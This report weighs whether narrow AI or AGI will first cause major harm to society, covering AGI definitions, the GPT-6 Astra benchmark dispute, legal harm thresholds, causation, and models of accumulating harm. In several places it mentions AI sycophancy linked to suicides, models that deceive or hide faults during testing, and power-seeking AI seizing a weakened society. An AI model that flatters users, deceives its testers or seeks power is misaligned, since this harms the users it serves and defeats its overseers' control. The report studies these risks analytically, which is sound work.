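# Will narrow AI or artificial general intelligence cause the first major harm to society?

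## What the question asks: kinds of AI, sizes of harm and degrees of cause

Artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from software that ranks social media posts to chatbots that write computer code and draft contracts. Writers on its dangers tend to worry either about systems of limited scope that are already in use, or about a system with the full range of human mental abilities, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The question is which of the two will first do major harm to society, for example through a war, a pandemic or an economic crash. The answer a government expects would affect where it begins. If it expects limited systems to do the first major harm, it would start with trading programs and targeting software, whereas if it expects general systems to do so, it would start with the few companies that train the largest models.

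Much of the disagreement comes from the question's wording, which doesn't specify which systems count as narrow, how many deaths or dollars make a harm major, or how much of the harm the AI must have caused. Researchers and legislators have published definitions that bear on all three, and the answer depends on which definitions are used.

### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and AGI

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or one field. A standard example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It does this better than the world's top scientists, but it does nothing else. General-purpose AI is a model that handles many unrelated tasks, whether or not it matches people at most of them. The large language models behind ChatGPT are examples. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work, and there is no agreed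 example of it. The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of that year already qualified, because they had the breadth of ability that mattered. Others say no system qualifies yet.

The usual division into narrow AI and AGI leaves out the systems that most people now mean when they talk about AI. The leading models of 2026 are not narrow, and whether they are AGI is disputed. If one of them helped cause a disaster, someone who denies that AGI exists would have to classify it as a narrow AI disaster, even though the model can also translate poetry and fix software, while someone who thinks AGI has arrived would classify it as an AGI disaster. They would then disagree about which kind of AI caused major harm first, even if they agreed on all the facts of the case.

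*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced the "Levels of AGI", an early attempt at finer classes of AI. It classifies systems by generality and performance. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do, and is either narrow or general. Performance is how well the system does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" system equals or is somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Position* classed AlphaFold as Superhuman Narrow AI and ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as Emerging AGI. A general system's grade is the level it reaches on most tasks. ChatGPT was already Competent at short essays and simple code, but language models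 at the time were still Emerging in mathematics and factual accuracy.

That label makes it harder to say whether narrow AI or AGI caused harm first. Read literally, it makes a 2023 chatbot a kind of AGI, and the grid has no cell for a general model that is not AGI. Morris and colleagues did write that "Competent AGI", which no public system had then reached, best fits what many earlier authors meant by the term. They chose not to specify which tasks a model must pass, or what share of them, so the grid alone is not enough to grade a 2026 model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, still reported systems from about 2024 as Emerging. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the grid because generality comes in degrees, and they propose five levels of it, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and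 how varied those tasks are. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which presents itself as a continuation of the DeepMind work, offers a taxonomy of the mental abilities an AGI would need, arguing that existing tests miss part of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it scores AI on ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed from more than a century of intelligence test data. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and AGI means 100%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's results were very uneven, with full marks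 in mathematics and in reading and writing, 9 points out of 10 for general knowledge, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning stable new things from recent experience.

An average lets one ability pay for another, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to that. In people, it points out, an extreme deficit in one faculty usually means serious impairment overall. Its remedy is to compute the score with an adjustable exponent *p*. The usual formula for such a mean is

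$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of full marks on ability *i* and *n* is the number of abilities, here ten. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 has its 57%. Put the published marks through the formula with *p* = ½ and the result is 49%. As *p* approaches zero the formula approaches the geometric mean, in which a single zero wipes out everything else, and GPT-5 ends up with nothing. The distance to AGI therefore depends a good deal on how far one lets a model's algebra make up for its missing memory.

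*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines several families of AGI definitions, concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail the psychometric definition because it requires parity across the whole profile. The paper also criticizes this definition for leaving out autonomous agency and not specifying whether good performance on request is enough. This matters for harm because, on one reading, a system could score 100% and still do nothing until someone typed a question.

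### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and declared the AGI era. Its main evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn the rules and then plan. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it counts a player's actions as well as wins. It compares that count with the median number of actions among the people who completed each level, in trials with about 500 members of the public whom it did not select for skill at puzzles.

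ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, which differ because of the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can carry over from one step to the next. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in that harness.

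OpenAI led with the higher figure. Press coverage then compared it with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a correction of its earlier reporting, explained that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. The newer model's score is still about eight times the earlier one's.

Staff at ARC Prize praised Astra but declined to call it AGI. OpenAI's launch post quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt, who described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He based this on a result from the Provider Adapter harness, in which Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Mike Knoop, a co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI.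 It repeated its reasoning that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format, fixed mechanics and definite endings.

On ARC Prize's own definition the refusal looks right, since no single family of games can show that a system is able to learn *any* skill a person can. The doubters' case has weakened, though. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than machines even at games the machines could finish, and Astra overturned that expectation. The result's bearing on the other two definitions is much less clear. ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning within a game, but not whether a model remembers what it learned a week earlier. GPT-5 scored zero for that ability on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, whose published scores stop at GPT-5. Placing Astra on the DeepMind grid would require the list of tasks that the grid's creators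 left for later.

Both camps can accept calling Astra general-purpose AI. The label doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI, but it lets people record what the model does in the world before that argument is over. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took another model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% on the same test to clearing every level. People who attribute an achievement to "the model" may therefore be describing a combination of model, memory and tools, and the same will be true when they attribute damage.

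### Two sizes of harm

"Major" needs a numerical definition because the events people have in mind differ by orders of magnitude. This report's lower threshold is one event with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It comes from a "pre-mortem" published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, which examines a large AI-enabled terrorist attack before any has happened, in the hope of preventing it. Stephen Casper, a co-author, gave the threshold in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* and said he and his colleagues had taken it from laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

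California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, is one such law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The figure of 50 has no deep justification, and a California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier 2025 draft with nearly the same wording gives it as 100.

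The lower line keeps the Californian act's numbers and its single incident, but drops its restrictions on the type of model and the route to harm. The act covers only foundation models, which it describes as trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks, and only those whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. A narrow system can never meet these conditions, so under the full definition the first major harm would always come from general-purpose AI, whatever harm trading programs or targeting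 software had already done.

The upper line is more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Both figures come from a severity scale made for comparing many risks at once, where they are examples of the highest of five levels, "catastrophic". Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. It was a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous reasons and may revise their answers. The experts' estimates of how likely such outcomes are appear later, with the other forecasts.

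The two lines weigh deaths against money differently. The lower line pairs 50 deaths with $1 billion, or $20 million per death, while the upper line pairs 1 million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. From the lower line to the upper, the money grows 100-fold and the deaths 20,000-fold. A financial crisis at the lower line therefore has to grow far less to reach the upper line than a war or an epidemic does, so a verdict on which kind of AI crosses the upper line first will favour the kind most used in finance. Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors at each level of their scale may not be equivalent. The lower line also spans two levels of that scale, since 50 deaths count as "substantial" harm and $1 billion counts as "severe", one level up.

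The word "catastrophic" is used for harms of very different sizes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves it for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people, while in California 51 serious injuries are enough. California's threshold also requires a single event, but some candidates for major harm, such as a slow rise in mortality, build up without one.

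### Degrees of cause

Some kind of software is present at almost every modern disaster, so an AI's presence is not enough to show that it caused the harm. The test is to compare the harm that occurred, *H*, with the harm that would have occurred without the AI, *H*₀. The line in question is *L*.

The AI is the decisive cause when *H* lies above the line and *H*₀ does not. It is a contributing cause when it made the harm likelier or larger, but people or other systems could have produced a harm of that size anyway. When investigators know that someone used an AI but have no evidence that *H* and *H*₀ differ, the AI was present without shown effect. This last category describes the evidence, so a later inquiry can move a case out of it.

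The same AI can be decisive at one line and only a contributor at another. Suppose a program's trades push losses in a market crash from $95 billion to $105 billion. The program is decisive at the $100 billion line but only contributed at the $1 billion line, because losses would have far exceeded $1 billion without it.

Legislators have faced the same comparison. The Californian act requires only a material contribution, a weaker test than decisive cause, and its list of definitions does not specify how much is material. It does exclude the risk from information that a model gives out if anyone could find that information in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If an attacker copies from a chatbot what he could have found in a library book, he has used AI, but the risk from that information does not count under the act. The exclusion is sensible, but it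 shows how much a verdict depends on *H*₀, which nobody observes. Investigators have to estimate it from similar cases, from experiments in which some people have the AI and others do not, or from a reconstruction of the event.

Whether anyone intended the harm is a separate question from what caused it, but existing schemes tend to combine the two. Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what bears primary responsibility. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm, and the AI may work exactly as designed. In misalignment, the system pursues something its makers did not want. Systemic risks arise from interactions among many systems and institutions, with no one intending the result. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that many risks fit none of these categories neatly. Saeri and colleagues similarly put harm that requires a person to wield the AI under weapons and cyberattacks, and harm that could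 equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident under dangerous capabilities.

Whether a person intended a harm is a poor guide to how much an AI caused it. If a man makes a nerve agent that he could never have made without a chatbot's guidance, he intends all the deaths that follow, but the chatbot is still a decisive cause of them. An AI system that breaks into a power company's network without instructions, on a day when a storm was about to bring down the grid anyway, has at most contributed to the blackout. The kind of AI doesn't determine intent either. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on its own scale, from a tool under a person's full control to a fully autonomous agent, and note that people may choose to run a very capable system at a low level of autonomy.

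### An invented bank run

An imaginary case shows how these choices interact. A financial website uses a chatbot to write short news items. One morning the chatbot writes an item falsely saying that a mid-sized bank has frozen withdrawals, and the site publishes it without an editor checking it. A trading program, built only to trade bank shares based on headlines, picks up the item and sells heavily. By noon the share price has halved. Depositors see the fall and move their money, and the bank closes that evening. Nobody planned the collapse or died from it, but shareholders and large depositors have lost $4 billion.

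In the first case, we assume that the bank was sound and that no other source carried the rumour or would have set off the selling. There would have been no false item without the chatbot, and the item would have gone largely unnoticed until the bank denied it if the trading program had not been there. Both were necessary for the loss to pass $1 billion, so each is a decisive cause at the lower line.

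| How one counts | Which kind did the harm |
|---|---|
| Two classes, with AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it | Narrow AI, because the chatbot has no other box |
| Two classes, with AGI as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig understood it | Narrow AI and AGI together |
| Three classes, every decisive cause counts | Narrow AI and general-purpose AI together |
| Three classes, only the first link in the chain counts | General-purpose AI |
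| Three classes, only the last system to act counts | Narrow AI |
| Upper line | Neither, since $4 billion is too small |
| Full wording of the Californian act | Neither, since no listed route applies |

The first row assumes that the chatbot scores below 100% on the ten abilities, as GPT-5 did. On the DeepMind grid, a chatbot of the 2023 type is "Emerging AGI", which is below the "Competent" level that most earlier definitions of AGI described. Whether it counts as AGI therefore depends on whether the reader accepts the "Emerging" level as AGI.

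Small changes in the background facts matter as much as the definitions. If the rumour was already spreading on social media and the trading program would have acted on it there, the chatbot is only a contributing cause and narrow AI alone is decisive. If a dozen human traders were reading the same website and would have sold within the hour, the trading program is no longer decisive and general-purpose AI alone is. If the bank was insolvent and would have closed within the month with the same losses, neither system was decisive, because the run changed only when the bank closed. If the trading firm kept no record of what its program had picked up that morning, an investigator might have to list the chatbot as present without shown effect, regardless of its actual role.

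If a short seller, someone who profits when a share falls, tricked the chatbot into writing the false item, Grey and Segerie's scheme would class the event as misuse rather than systemic risk, and the police would have a suspect. The losses would be the same, and they still would not have happened without both systems. Every entry in the table would stay the same except perhaps the last. For that entry, a prosecutor would still have to show that the model gave expert help with a weapon, acted without meaningful supervision in a way that amounts to a crime, or escaped control.

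## Arguments about which kind of AI will do major harm first

The loss in the hypothetical bank run required both a chatbot and a trading program, but writers usually focus on the danger from one kind of system. Few directly address which kind will do major harm first. Most are trying to show that some danger is real or neglected, so a reader who wants to know which harm comes first has to add a premise or two, and these are often weaker than the writer's own.

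### Uneven progress

*AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, makes the most direct case that narrow AI will do major harm first. It notes that abilities improve at different speeds, so a model can beat every person at one kind of task and remain poor at another. Some disasters require ability in only one dangerous field, whereas AGI requires every ability in its definition, including the slowest to improve. If progress stays uneven, the article concludes, the first risks to society as a whole will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". The article makes an exception for loss of control over AI, which it accepts does depend on AGI.

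GPT-5's scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale are good evidence that AI progress is uneven. AI that is capable in only one field is also plausibly enough for some disasters. For example, a biologist who wants to release a new pathogen doesn't need software that is also competent in unrelated fields such as law.

Harm that comes before AGI need not come from narrow AI, as Transformer's own examples show. Only the biology model is plainly narrow. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose extreme sycophancy, or readiness to flatter users and agree with them, may have played a significant part in several suicides, could also write code and summarise reports, so it was a general-purpose model with uneven abilities. Transformer also cites the upheaval in the job market for translators. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment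 Institute, 2025) that large language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation application, so at least part of that upheaval probably comes from general-purpose models. Another of Transformer's examples is a model that helps a non-expert build a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. That person would need advice on several subjects, which a chatbot is better suited to give than a specialised program.

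If general-purpose AI is treated as a separate category from narrow AI and AGI, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the first major harm will probably come before AGI. To conclude that narrow AI will cause it, one must also assume that a specialised system will reach the dangerous ability before a general-purpose model does.

Narrow AI is most likely to do major harm first where training data are plentiful, the task is fairly self-contained and the data don't go out of date. Changing one person's mind may be such a task. Millions of people can give detailed feedback, persuading one of them depends little on events elsewhere, and human psychology changes slowly. A firm could therefore train a narrow AI persuader that would lose most debates but work well on people who weren't on their guard. Across a whole electorate, it would probably have a weak effect on each voter. A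 stronger version, aimed at a few ministers, might change a government's decision.

But even a superhuman tool in a dangerous field may do little damage. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software vulnerabilities for years, and that anyone can download them. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to the systems under test, so the tools became a core part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that early network worms upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Still, the case shows that a tool can surpass humans long before it does major harm, if it ever does.

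A defender of the uneven-progress argument can reply that software is unusually easy to repair. A company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, but nobody can protect people from a new virus in a comparable way. This reply has some force, though it limits the argument to fields where defence is slow.

### Systems already in use

Narrow AI also has a head start because it has been in use for years. An AI can do harm only where people have given it something to control or an audience to influence, and most of those roles have gone to narrow systems, which trade shares, rank posts and guide weapons. The main premise of this argument comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, and much less from its development.

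A system's long service can also count against the argument. Its operators have had time to find its faults, and each year without a major harm is some evidence that the next will pass without one. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last. Among the companies, safety and commercial success went together. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

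That record is reassuring only where people can see what went wrong. When a driverless car hits somebody, people can see the wreck and blame the manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media feeds. Critics blame the feeds for many social ills, but the research remains inconclusive and contested, and regulators have been slow to act. A clean record for a feed could mean that it does little harm, or that nobody has managed to measure the harm.

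A narrow system can be dangerous without taking any action itself. If software could track a government's missile submarines, that government might fear that it couldn't retaliate after a nuclear attack, and so be tempted to strike first. Surveillance software could let a small elite hold on to power with fewer loyal officials. The deaths would then come from a war or a dictatorship, and the AI's part would be hard to isolate. Narrow AI can also do milder harm. It has already made social media more addictive, and this could become a large public health problem without becoming a catastrophe, since most people manage to avoid even heroin. But such a problem could cause many times more than 50 deaths without any single event that would cross the lower line.

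A more specific argument is that an expert with bad intent can do nearly everything an attack requires, so he has little use for a general assistant and needs only a tool for the one step he can't do. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites a chemical example, in which the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals investigated whether machine learning could help create poisons resembling the nerve agent VX. The paper also mentions retrosynthesis software, which works backwards from a molecule to the reactions that would make it.

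One such expert might be enough to cause major harm, so it hardly matters that they are rare. It is less clear that he would have no other way past the obstacle. If he could have hired a colleague or spent a year learning the technique, the tool is only a contributing cause. A general-purpose model might also do the step just as well, in which case his example no longer supports the view that narrow AI will do major harm first. The trials of chatbots and specialised biology models, described later, bear on that comparison.

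### Breadth, reach and action

One argument that general-purpose AI will do major harm first is that it could help people who lack more than one of the skills they need. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes the worry that language models could advise groups that would otherwise be incapable of making a biological weapon. A specialised design program is of little use to such a group, because its members might not know what to ask of it or what to do with the output. In February 2025, Bales judged that existing models probably didn't add much to the risk of such weapons spreading, but that this could change as models improved.

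A general-purpose model can help an attacker with every step of an ordinary email fraud, whereas a narrow tool helps with one. The attacker has to search social media for personal details, choose victims who have posted them, write a convincing message to each, and then exploit the accounts whose passwords he has stolen. Narayanan and Kapoor use this sequence to show that a model often can't detect when it is helping a criminal, since none of the individual tasks is inherently malicious.

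However, a biological attacker needs more than a model's advice. Kapoor and Narayanan list materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge, meaning skill learned through practice. They propose stopping attackers at this stage, for example by screening orders for synthetic biological material. They are less confident about computer attacks, and name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk. Attackers can target these systems entirely through software, without buying materials or using a laboratory.

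General-purpose AI has also spread quickly. By one comparison, 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this comparison because a PC cost far more than access to a chatbot and because it ignores how many hours people spend using either. Social media feeds also reach enormous numbers of people, so reach alone doesn't suggest that general-purpose AI will do major harm first. Deliberate misuse is easier with a chatbot because users can ask it for almost anything, while they can't set a feed a task. But a popular feed is as plausible a source as a popular chatbot for accidental harm of the kind that GPT-4o may have done.

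Agents can take a wider range of actions than earlier programs. A trading program can already act thousands of times a day without being general, but its worst errors are bad trades, which its designers can cap. An agent that writes code, sends messages and spends money can fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that companies will give such agents much to control until they are reliable. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone let it run something important. This argument works well for faults that appear in small tasks, but less well for a fault that appears only once a system has wide access, or that the system conceals during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have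 already shown some deception, which they regard as an engineering problem. They were writing in April 2025, and the incidents since then are a better test of their argument than a hypothetical example.

General-purpose models may also take over the work of narrow ones. Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in computing as a ladder, where each rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a machine to do a new task. Machine learning, for example, replaced hand-written rules with training examples. If this trend continues, general-purpose models will replace narrow systems in markets, media and armed forces, and could then cause harm there. Narrow AI's head start in deployment would shrink every year.

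General-purpose models are taking over from narrow systems more slowly than the ladder suggests. Social media recommendation uses increasingly general learning methods, but the surrounding code can run to about a million lines, and people still write much of it by hand. However, a general-purpose model can help cause harm without replacing a whole system. In the bank run, it replaced only the person who wrote the news items. Partial replacement makes it more likely that both kinds of AI will contribute to the first major harm.

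### Disasters by level of AI

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort several dozen disaster scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by whose will or error causes the disaster. They find that different disasters dominate at each level of AI. Their timeline begins with narrow AI, followed by "young" AI, which has slightly more than human abilities and has begun to improve itself, and eventually by "mature" AI, which has taken over the Earth. In the narrow AI scenarios, people are still the main agents, and they cause an accident in critical infrastructure, use AI for dangerous biotechnology or give a robotic army the wrong command.

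In their most developed scenario for narrow AI, a government or a criminal writes a computer virus with some grasp of human language. The virus reads a victim's email and writes a message that looks like part of an existing conversation, perhaps offering the new version of an article. The victim installs the virus, which adapts itself to whatever hardware it finds. The damage depends on how many machines it reaches and what they can do. Threatening humanity might take billions of robots, or only a few of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

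Turchin and Denkenberger expect this threat to grow if superintelligent AI comes late and dangerous hardware is widespread by then. Narrow AI's chance of causing the first disaster therefore depends on how long more capable systems take to arrive. They consider later systems the greater danger, and estimate that AI failures will be most likely and most serious between the first self-improving AI and the moment when AI gains global power.

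This classification is less useful for this question than its layout suggests. It covers only human extinction and the end of civilization, which are far above the upper line. Its dates come from a 2017 survey in which researchers estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Its narrow class includes a "robotic brain" with some language and other abilities. A virus that converses, searches for security flaws and adapts to unfamiliar machines needs several unrelated abilities, and in 2026 its author would probably build it around a general-purpose model. The virus scenario makes a catastrophe before AGI plausible, but gives little reason to expect narrow AI in particular to cause it.

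Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to the picture behind such timelines, in which very advanced AI is a mind with its own goals. In his alternative, research and development produce a growing collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones, until the collection can do nearly anything. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that published his report, says that agents are one class of product in this model and that progress doesn't require them.

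If Drexler is right, AGI may never arrive as a single system. Harm would come from one bounded service or from several in combination, and whether it counted as harm from narrow AI or from AGI would depend on whether an investigator blamed one service or the whole collection. For example, a service that designs weapons is narrow by itself but belongs to a collection that is general.

People may want agents anyway. A manufacturer can buy accounting, design and sales as separate services, but someone who just wants more money would rather tell one agent to earn it. Language models are another difficulty, because each one offers many services. Four years after his report, Drexler admitted in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years* that the technology had diverged far from what he had anticipated, though he thought his abstract model still fitted quite well. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*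 keeps the central idea that people can steer very capable AI through structured workflows without autonomous agents. People can do this, but whether they will depends on what they choose to buy and how closely they supervise it.

### Deployment and control

Narayanan and Kapoor think those choices matter more than how general a system is. They call AI a normal technology, meaning one like electricity or the internet, whose large effects arrive slowly and remain under human control. Inventors develop a new method, companies turn it into products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Electricity had still not raised measured productivity nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines before it saved them much. Harm therefore needn't rise suddenly when AI methods suddenly become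 more general.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is the contrast between self-driving cars and social media feeds. Both use AI for one job, so generality can't explain why safety fared better with self-driving cars than with social media. They attribute the difference to how easily people can trace a harm to the product, and to the century that society has had to develop safety standards for transport. Two cases are very few, and they don't show what would happen if a general-purpose model did either job. Still, they show that predicting where the harm will come from requires knowing more than the kind of AI.

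AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control is enough without alignment (making a system's aims match what its makers intend). If the AI Futures Project is right about speed, institutions will have little time to learn from small failures before large ones become possible, which strengthens the case that general AI will do major harm first.

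Kapoor and Narayanan also make an exception, which may matter more for which kind of AI does major harm first. In their later essay, they note that attackers don't have to adopt technology as slowly as organisations do. A hospital must train staff and satisfy regulators before it relies on a new model, while a criminal can start using it the same day. They also say that openly available models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. Their view therefore implies that accidents should come from systems that institutions have already put in charge of something, which are often narrow, while misuse could come from the most capable model an attacker can get, which is likely to be general-purpose. Their original essay excludes military AI, so it makes no forecast about war, although war is one of the most likely settings for more than 50 deaths.

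### Harms that build up

All these arguments are based on the assumption that the first major harm will be an event with a date, but Kasirzadeh describes a way in which it might not be. She contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. One is a sudden disaster from a superintelligent system. She calls this route "decisive", but this report calls it "single-event" because "decisive cause" already has another meaning. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken society over years until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

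The accumulative route begins with local disturbances from several kinds of AI, such as errors in a trading system or a wave of false news. The effects spread through links between markets, governments and armed forces. They grow, either because one system builds on another's errors or because they feed back on themselves. In one example of feedback, citizens resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken. Eventually society crosses a threshold beyond which a small shock can cause rapid change.

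Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are full of security holes, and surveillance is almost universal. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading has made markets more fragile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation hinder every attempt to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

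Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interactions. She calls the complexity an advantage because it encourages people to monitor thresholds and look for early warnings. That answer is weak, because a model that fits almost any sequence of troubles explains little until somebody specifies which sequences would count against it. Kasirzadeh herself asks for computer simulations to develop the hypothesis further.

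Bales reaches a similar position through three separate claims, which makes his version easier to test. He calls it a polycrisis. AI will cause several distinct harms; their interaction will make the total much worse than their sum; and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. If $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ are the harms that each factor would do alone, and $H$ is the harm that they do together, the claim about interaction is

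$$H \gg h_1 + h_2 + \cdots + h_n$$

This matters even at the lower line of 50 deaths. Suppose a cyberattack on a city's hospitals would kill 20 people alone, and a false rumour about emergency clinics would kill 10. When both happen on the same weekend, 70 people die, because patients whom the hospitals turn away have heard the rumour and stay at home. Each is a decisive cause, because the toll would have stayed below 50 if only one of them had happened. If a general-purpose agent carried out the attack and a feed run by narrow AI spread the rumour, both kinds of AI caused the harm together.

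Bales expects the harms to interact because some of them reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest and weaken the state. Repeated attacks and accidents use up money, staff and patience, much as Covid left parts of the British health system with little spare capacity. Rich people can protect themselves from the damage, which gives some of the most powerful people less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is. The individual harms can be modest by the standards of this question. Bales's example of a costly cyberattack, the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, cost £92 million, well below the lower line.

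He concedes that interactions can also reduce harm. A dramatic accident, for example, might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He leaves such cases aside because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong, and he claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study. Forecasting which harm will come first would require estimating both effects. He also argues that power-seeking AI would find it easier to take over a society already in polycrisis. Harm from narrow systems could therefore come first and raise the chance of a later disaster from AGI.

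After a collapse, it would be hard to tell whether harms had accumulated or a single event had caused it, because in both cases the collapse itself can happen within days. An investigator would have to examine the years before it. The table lists questions to ask, based on Kasirzadeh's distinctions, and adds one about the trigger.

| Question | Single-event catastrophe | Accumulated catastrophe |
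|---|---|---|
| Was society weakening beforehand? | Recovery from earlier shocks was as quick as ever | Each shock took longer to recover from |
| Where did the disruption start? | One system accounts for most of the damage | Several unrelated systems share it |
| How did it spread? | Outward from that system into almost everything | Through particular sectors, whose troubles then made one another worse |
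| Would the same trigger have done as much damage ten years earlier? | Yes, or nearly | No |

Comparing countries could help show whether earlier harms from AI make a later shock worse. If the same cyberattack hit two countries with similar power grids, and the one with more previous disinformation and job losses suffered far more, that would support the idea that harms accumulate. The investigator would still have to show that AI, rather than a recession or a bad government, had caused the earlier troubles.

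Even when harm accumulates, it matters what came first. In Kasirzadeh's story, a blackout across three continents would probably pass the upper line by itself, and some of the earlier cyberattacks on power grids and communication networks would probably have passed the lower one. Investigators could date those events and try to identify the systems that caused them. The question becomes much harder when the harm includes no large event. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on attackers, whereas they worry about companies and people who use AI to advance their ordinary interests. They expect this to cause harms including job losses, greater inequality and the decline of the free press, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Any deaths from such changes would be visible only in comparisons of whole populations over time, and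 by then both narrow and general-purpose systems might have been in use for years.

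## Two simple models of what decides the order

The two models below use illustrative numbers, not estimates. They help with two of the disputes above, which are partly about arithmetic. One is whether an attacker gains more from a tool that does one thing very well or from an assistant that helps somewhat with everything. The other is whether narrow AI's head start can outlast the growth of general systems, which here include both general-purpose AI and AGI.

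### A chain of steps

Suppose an attack has four steps and fails if any one of them fails. If $p_i$ is the attacker's chance of completing step *i* after completing the earlier ones, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

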